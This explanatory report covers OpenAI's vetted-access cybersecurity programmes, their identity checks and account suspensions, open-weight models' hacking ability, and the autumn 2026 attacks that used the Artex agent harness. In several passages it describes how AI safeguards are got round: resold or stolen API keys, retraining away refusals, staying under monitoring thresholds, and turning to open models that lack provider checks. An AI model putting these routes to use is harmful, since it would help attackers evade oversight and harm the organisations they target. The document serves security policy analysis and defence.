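OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security workers, on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

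OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request, since the person asking might want to fix the flaws or exploit them. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting such requests had got in the way of honest work. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce these obstacles, and teams that needed a more permissive model had to apply to an invitation-only programme.

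In April OpenAI set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Willison (2026), who found the announcement difficult to follow, wrote that users verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the identity company Persona processes.

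Approved users always faced some limits. Under the May rules, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the safeguards still blocked them from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

In August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Red adds specialist models for developing exploits and testing defences. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, including bypassing logins and chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

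Removing the server-side checks therefore made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused them. Unlike Anthropic, whose Fable and Mythos models share weights, OpenAI trained a separate model for customers who need this kind of help. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence, for which OpenAI recommends it. The specialist model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse at an open-ended task of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports.

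By late November, OpenAI had these rules for its newer models:

| Model | No approval | Blue approval only | Red approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
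| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

The rule for Astra is probably stricter because GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI is working to offer fewer refusals on Astra to Blue users as well. Even approved customers have the standard safeguards until an administrator turns on Daybreak for particular people or projects.

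### Proving who holds the account

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes two identity controls. The first, identity proofing, connects an account to a real person through a government ID and other evidence, such as the condition of the person's device. The second protects the account at each later login. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a physical key. A criminal can trick someone into revealing a password and then use it from anywhere, but can't easily copy a credential that never leaves the key.

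OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to comply. Each needs an eligible paid plan and two secure login methods, at least one of them a certified hardware key. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet the hardware requirement.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for companies. Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is eligible and suitable. Red customers must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins centrally. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has registered, so a stolen API key shouldn't work from the thief's own computer.

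### What happens when an account looks suspicious

Most API customers never apply for Daybreak, but OpenAI still monitors what they send to any model it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the consequences, and its rules apply whichever harness the customer uses.

OpenAI uses automated systems to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. If the signs pass certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model while it reviews the activity. The harness then receives an error with the code "cyber_policy" instead of an answer. A customer who believes OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

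In OpenAI's API, an "organization" is a customer's account, and a company may send requests from thousands of its own users through one. The company can attach a safety identifier to each request, a string that stands for one user. OpenAI may then suspend a single user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the entire organization, cutting off all its users.

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. The thresholds apply to them too, but OpenAI can also return an error for a single suspicious request, presumably because it can't examine that request later. If the model's answer is arriving in pieces, the error can come partway through, when the harness may already have shown the user the beginning.

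### One malicious customer among 2,000

Suppose a software company sells a coding assistant to 2,000 customers. The assistant is a custom harness that sends every request to GPT-5.6 Sol through one API organisation. One customer starts using it to look for a way into another firm's servers, and the harness has no check to stop this.

If the company doesn't use identifiers, OpenAI can't readily separate this customer's requests from everyone else's. When the suspicious activity passes the threshold, OpenAI may suspend the company's access to the model. If the suspension lasts seven days, the company loses 14,000 customer-days of service because of one person. While it appeals, the company has to search its own logs to find the customer responsible. It might keep the assistant running on a model with a lower cyber rating, but the assistant would probably do worse work.

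With identifiers, OpenAI can review the activity, issue warnings and suspend one user without affecting the other 1,999 customers. The errors all concern that user, so the company knows which account to investigate and can close it.

Identifiers matter more as a company gains customers. In an invented example, if each of 2,000 customers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a suspension in any given week, the chance that at least one would do so that week would be 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18%. Over a year, it would be almost certain. The same calculation applies to both real attacks and false alarms, and OpenAI acknowledges that its systems will occasionally flag legitimate research.

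The company's own sign-up process limits how well this works. If the suspended customer can sign up again under another name, the new account will have a new identifier. OpenAI can still act against the whole organisation, so the company has a reason to keep such customers out.

### Different protections in the API and in Codex

OpenAI says in *Cybersecurity checks* that its API safeguards differ from those in Codex. It also describes Codex's sandbox and an application's review of tool calls as separate from the API safeguards. Someone who moves from Codex to their own harness is therefore subject to different server checks.

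The difference is most noticeable after a request is flagged. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in April, Codex sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills, and notified the user. An API customer may instead get only an error, and the harness developer must decide what the program does next.

The two sets of safeguards also overlap. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added checks in both the API and Codex that can delay or withhold an answer. If an account sends many risky requests, these checks can temporarily apply to everything it sends to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, even a question about a recipe. Recent activity in Codex can also affect the same person's requests in ChatGPT.

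The safeguards can also depend on the type of request. Developers can reach GPT-6.1 Terra through an older API interface, but the standard safeguards always apply there, even for approved customers. An approved defender who uses that interface therefore gets more refusals than they would where their approval applies.

The separation has more serious consequences for customers with Daybreak access. OpenAI can approve a security firm to test a client's network, but the approval doesn't keep the firm's harness within that network. If the model mistypes an address and scans a stranger's server, the scan still comes from an approved account. *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers to compare each sensitive tool call with the approved scope, pause risky calls for human review, keep logs and set independent limits on file and network access. If the reviewer is unavailable, the harness should refuse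 the action. Codex users can get much of this from its sandbox and automatic review, which OpenAI has been encouraging Daybreak customers to use. Developers who write their own harness have to build these controls themselves.

### Late detection and borrowed identities

A threshold on accumulated activity can stop an attack only after some of it has happened. OpenAI publishes neither the thresholds in *Cybersecurity checks* nor the usual time between the first suspicious request and a suspension. Keeping the thresholds secret is sensible, since an attacker who knew them could try to stay just below them, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI typically stops an intruder after ten minutes or ten days. The delay matters more for a theft that takes an hour than for a campaign that lasts weeks, and a suspension can't recover data that has already left a victim's network.

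Identity checks have a different weakness, because they confirm who someone is but not what that person intends. A hardware key makes a verified account harder to steal, but the owner can still misuse the account or let someone else log in. People who buy access from illegal resellers avoid the identity check.

A seven-day suspension may lose an honest company with one account a week's business, while a criminal with ten accounts can switch to another. OpenAI says it wants to detect coordination between accounts. Signs such as similar requests could help it do so, but linking accounts on weak evidence risks punishing unrelated customers.

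The verification can fail. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, apologised and asked them to apply again. It did not say whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed the check.

### Privacy

Finding patterns usually requires keeping records. By default, OpenAI keeps API abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Hospitals, banks and law firms may have promised their clients that no outside company will hold such data. Zero data retention lets them keep that promise, but it leaves the provider with much less evidence about past requests.

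Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's response to this conflict, a 30-day retention rule, with a system OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. In OpenAI's system, the records stay in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys only the customer holds. Automated checks look for misuse across related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any risk, but not the text.

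This protects confidential material from OpenAI's staff, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. If the system labels a legitimate security test as an attack, no one at OpenAI can notice the mistake by reading the conversation. The customer has to investigate, then choose whether to share the evidence in an appeal. After written notice, OpenAI can also exclude a customer from zero retention for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content for people to review.

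### The burden on small defenders

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations as early participants. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the rest were technology or security companies. Access was even narrower when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest specialist model, in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company limited the model to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could supercharge attacks.

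Large companies rely on open-source software, and often one or two volunteers maintain it. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) accepts that vetted access gives defenders a useful head start, but argues that it favours firms that can afford the compliance work and leaves independent maintainers exposed once attackers get comparable tools.

The criticism is stronger for Red than for Blue. In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals. By late November it accepted new Red applications only from organisations, so a lone researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable may be unable to get a specialist model. A maintainer who mainly wants to find and fix bugs can apply for Blue and use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work, and by April its scheme for open-source projects, which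 includes free security scanning, had reached more than 1,000 of them.

Some people may be unable to use even Blue. It isn't available in every region, and members who lose their keys can recover their accounts only if they saved a recovery key, after a 48-hour wait. Support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain which check caused it. Volunteers have to sort out these problems in time they might have spent fixing software, while a large company can assign someone to do it.

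### Why OpenAI accepts these costs

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest tools to a few selected organisations. It mainly argues, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that risk depends on the user and the available oversight as well as on the model, so a single rule for everyone would either give attackers too much help or refuse too much honest work. OpenAI also doubts that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," and wants objective, increasingly automated checks to decide who gets access.

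The programme only partly fits that principle. Checking a government ID is objective, but OpenAI's judgement of whether a company is suitable for Red is much less so, and an applicant who can't learn why they failed has no way to check whether the criteria were fair. Some discretion is probably unavoidable for a model that completes nearly every advanced hacking request, because a criminal can pass an ID check.

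OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misaligned behaviour. It accepts these risks because it expects attackers to get powerful models anyway and wants defenders to find and fix flaws first. In February it predicted that many providers would soon offer models with strong cyber capabilities, including open-weight models. If that is right, refusing to help defenders would delay fixes without keeping those capabilities from attackers for long. Identity checks would also achieve less, because someone who downloads a model doesn't need an account.

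## Open-weight models and the attacks of autumn 2026

OpenAI's account reviews and Anthropic's classifiers work only on requests that reach those companies' servers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, behind their own harness, no company can screen the text, connect it with earlier activity or close an account. In autumn 2026, security agencies reported a rise in attacks that combined hacking harnesses with cheap open models. These reports provide some evidence of what attackers do when no provider can intervene.

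### What disappears with the provider

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but the new owner can weaken them with further training. Open-weight models may have few refusals for hacking tasks to begin with. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards rarely interfered in tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally but inconsistently refused tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

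The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits. But the model seemed to resist hijacking by prompt injection better than other Chinese open-weight models, which protects the person running it.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and added a classifier, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do that because people already have copies.

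Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, therefore had to take its precautions with GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed the release by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after the release.

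The permanence of open-weight models also benefits honest users. AISI points out that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it, and that private hosting keeps the user's data away from the provider. Hugging Face's investigators needed both the permanence and the privacy in July.

### Hardware, price and hosting

A large open-weight model is expensive to run privately. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the strongest American open-weight model. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill 1,100 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. That is nearly 70 times the 16 gigabytes that OpenAI's smaller open-weight model needs.

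Renting a hosted copy costs far less to start with. AISI compared costs at the prices that each developer advertises for its own service:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack using 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
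| The same | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 in the simulated attack but got less far than the Claude models. On short tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved, though, it cost about one forty-fifth as much.

Renting a hosted open-weight model is less private than downloading it, because the hosting company receives the text and can screen requests and ban customers if its rules require it. But those rules apply only to the company's own copy, so a banned customer can use the same model through another host or download it. Someone Anthropic bans can't take Fable 5 to a company with looser rules. Companies that rent out bare machines are less able to notice misuse, because they normally don't read what their customers' programs process.

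### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed ones. Barry's October report for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates the gap in hacking ability using a version of Epoch's capabilities index made up of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

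In December, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 337 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind.

One reason for the difference is that a model can be closer to the frontier in general work than in hacking. Another is that Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, after Epoch AI had made its estimate, so Barry could not have included them.

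This kind of gap also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December only because 29 days had passed. Epoch AI's gap would have grown to roughly eight months by then if no open-weight model had overtaken GLM-5.3 at hacking, but it would have shrunk if Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at hacking as at other work.

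GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on the long task AISI tried than on short ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that it matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and CAISI also judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a February model. AISI then tested it on a simulated 32-step attack through a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

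AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. An attacker would be stuck either way. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

Z.ai published more flattering figures for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Z.ai ran the comparison itself and had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's index, which combines several tests, is probably a better guide to the model's overall ability.

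These estimates are also of little use for judging what a hostile customer can get from a closed model. An attacker who can't get past Fable 5's classifiers may already do better with an open-weight model, even if Fable 5 is months ahead of it.

### What the delay gives defenders

AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. A defender with access to the strongest closed models can look for flaws that no open-weight model can yet find. The software's developer then has to write and release a fix, and customers have to install it, before an open-weight model catches up. This is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted defenders early access to their strongest models.

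Six months may be enough for a well-run company, but defenders can have much less time once a fix becomes public. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The model found the flaws by working backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers had made but users had not yet received.

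An attacker needs more than a working exploit. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, points out that someone using the Firefox exploit would also have to get people to visit a hostile website. Lambert sees this as one reason why an increase in vulnerabilities need not cause a proportional increase in harm.

The delay does not help against weaknesses that organisations have left open for years, because weaker models can already find them. The British government's cyber agency says these are the weaknesses attackers exploited this autumn.

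### Artex and the rise since September

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by three NCSC staff members, advises organisations facing agentic offensive frameworks. Martin reports that the NCSC does not consider the security tools these frameworks use new, because a typical attacker already had access to them. The frameworks change the speed, persistence and cost of attacks.

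Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, lists the weaknesses the NCSC found attackers using, including passwords that programmers had accidentally left in shared code, default passwords that nobody had changed, and services that required no login. An agent that checks every file and tries every password could take minutes to find a working password in a company's published code that a human intruder might never come across. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others left the attacker with a foothold inside the victim's network.

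The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent framework and mentioned five others. Artex is an open-source harness for security testing that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026. It works with almost any model, open or closed. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI alert of 13 November warning that criminals and states were using Artex. In some intrusions, attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also warned that Artex let people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once.

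The alert, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), connects Artex to large incidents. It describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Attackers also compromised ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other firms' computers, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to groups backed by the Chinese state.

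Artex's developer condemned the abuse, denied responsibility for it and removed the code from GitHub in October. As with the leaked source of Claude Code, the removal came too late. The FBI found that Artex was still spreading through forks, archived copies and a commercial version. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control pages visible on the public internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the removal. The count includes pages belonging to researchers and authorised testers, so it isn't a count of attackers.

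In mid-November, Americans also experienced a series of outages, including a Microsoft 365 failure and a nationwide halt to flights. People suspected Artex because the first outage came a day before the FBI's alert. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found that officials had not connected any of the outages to Artex.

### The European Commission breach

The best-known attack linked to Artex hit the European Commission, which detected it on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so its response may have caused part of the disruption. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom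 demand.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools but did not identify them. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, had identified Artex. CERT-EU is a plausible source because it was involved in the response, but neither it nor the Commission has publicly confirmed the link.

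Even if the official is right, Artex is only the harness. Nobody has said which model the attackers connected to it, so the case can't show what an open-weight model did or whether a provider's safeguards failed.

### Why attackers chose open models

The FBI has the most direct evidence of which models attackers used. It examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead of the rest. It attributed this to the models' capability, relatively low cost and lack of visible safeguards against this kind of work.

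The FBI did not say how much each reason mattered, and price alone could explain much of the choice. An agent that tries every way into hundreds of networks uses a lot of tokens, and AISI's figures show how much cheaper a DeepSeek model can be. If attackers had mainly wanted the strongest model without a provider's checks, GLM-5.3 would have been a more obvious choice than a range of models designed to be fast and cheap.

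Neither the FBI nor the NCSC says how many attackers first tried a closed model and gave up after a refusal or a suspension. The FBI's evidence also comes from the copies of Artex it could examine, which may belong to the less careful attackers. The NCSC says these frameworks produce a lot of traffic and are easy to detect, so a quieter group using another harness would be less likely to appear in any figures.

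A company may still have been able to intervene when an attacker used an open-weight model. DeepSeek and other hosts sell access to DeepSeek's models. Some of these attackers probably used the model this way, in which case a company received their requests and either did not recognise them as part of an attack or did not act.

If closed models' safeguards did push attackers towards DeepSeek, those attackers ended up with a weaker model. That might cause an attack on a strongly defended bank to fail, but the weaker model was good enough to break into a server that still had its factory password.

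The harness may have contributed to this. Faisal quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, as warning that sophisticated harnesses can turn accessible models such as DeepSeek into powerful offensive tools. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents, but Loui gave no measurements. Tests on ordinary programming suggest that a good harness adds little to a capable model. Artex could still help attackers a great deal if they lack the skill to build a harness themselves.

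Lambert questions whether open-weight models have changed the overall danger as much as people feared. In early October, he argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached similar ability and that little seemed to have happened in the month after its release.

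Epoch AI scored GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165, which suggests that GLM-5.3 was close but not quite equal. The month Lambert chose was also early. Later in October, a wave of critical vulnerabilities came to light and reports of hacks increased. By the end of the month he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. The autumn reports fit his idea of an acceleration fairly well, but they cover only a few months, and most of the attacks they describe seem to have used weaker models than GLM-5.3.

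### Resold and stolen access

The NCSC mentions illegal API resellers alongside cheap open models, but a reseller's customers avoid only the provider's identity checks. The provider's classifiers and the model's trained refusals still apply to every request.

If the provider closes the reseller's account, every customer behind it loses access, but the reseller can open another. While an account is open, the requests that make up one person's attack may be scattered among a hundred other customers' homework questions.

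Attackers also steal access to models. Amazon found groups with links to China using Artex to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale. According to Greig, the groups then used the stolen keys to run the models they needed to find more keys. The provider again receives every request, but the account belongs to an innocent customer, who may first learn of the theft from the bill. A company that protects its API keys also keeps attackers from using models at its expense.

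### The December warnings and defences on the target's side

On 1 December the NCSC turned from cheap models to frontier models. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh warns that their progress has changed the risks for all organisations. The attacks reported in November needed only known weaknesses. If open-weight models stay months behind the frontier, attackers who run them without a provider will also be able to find new weaknesses, and fixing known ones will no longer be enough.

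Four days later the FBI extended its warning about Artex to automated attack tools in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. "Super Intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents there were. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

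The British and American agencies give similar advice, and most of it is old. Organisations should find out which of their systems the internet can reach, take down what they don't need, install updates, and require more than a password to log in. The NCSC believes that such measures would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. They work whatever harness or model the attacker uses, because the target controls them. If the company in the earlier example changes the password published in its code, the old one becomes useless to an attacker, whether they use DeepSeek or Claude with a stolen key.

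Some of the advice is specific to agents. The NCSC recommends limiting how many requests each account or key can make, to hinder agents that try thousands of logins. Defenders can also watch for behaviour too fast for a person, such as creating several accounts within seconds. The FBI published 102 internet addresses from past attacks and noted that Artex sometimes includes its own name in its traffic. The FBI also warned that cloud companies reassign addresses and attackers change such labels, so neither is a dependable sign.

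The speed of an attack also affects how defenders respond. Suppose an intrusion sets off an alert at 11 p.m. and takes three hours to reach administrator control. If the security team reads the alert at 8 a.m., the attacker has had control for six hours. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI therefore wants systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the response afterwards. The FBI still wants a person to approve payments.

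Automatic containment will sometimes disconnect a healthy system because of a false alarm, which a hospital or payroll office may find almost as disruptive as an attack. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November post, has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. An organisation can limit the damage by deciding beforehand which systems can be disconnected without human approval.
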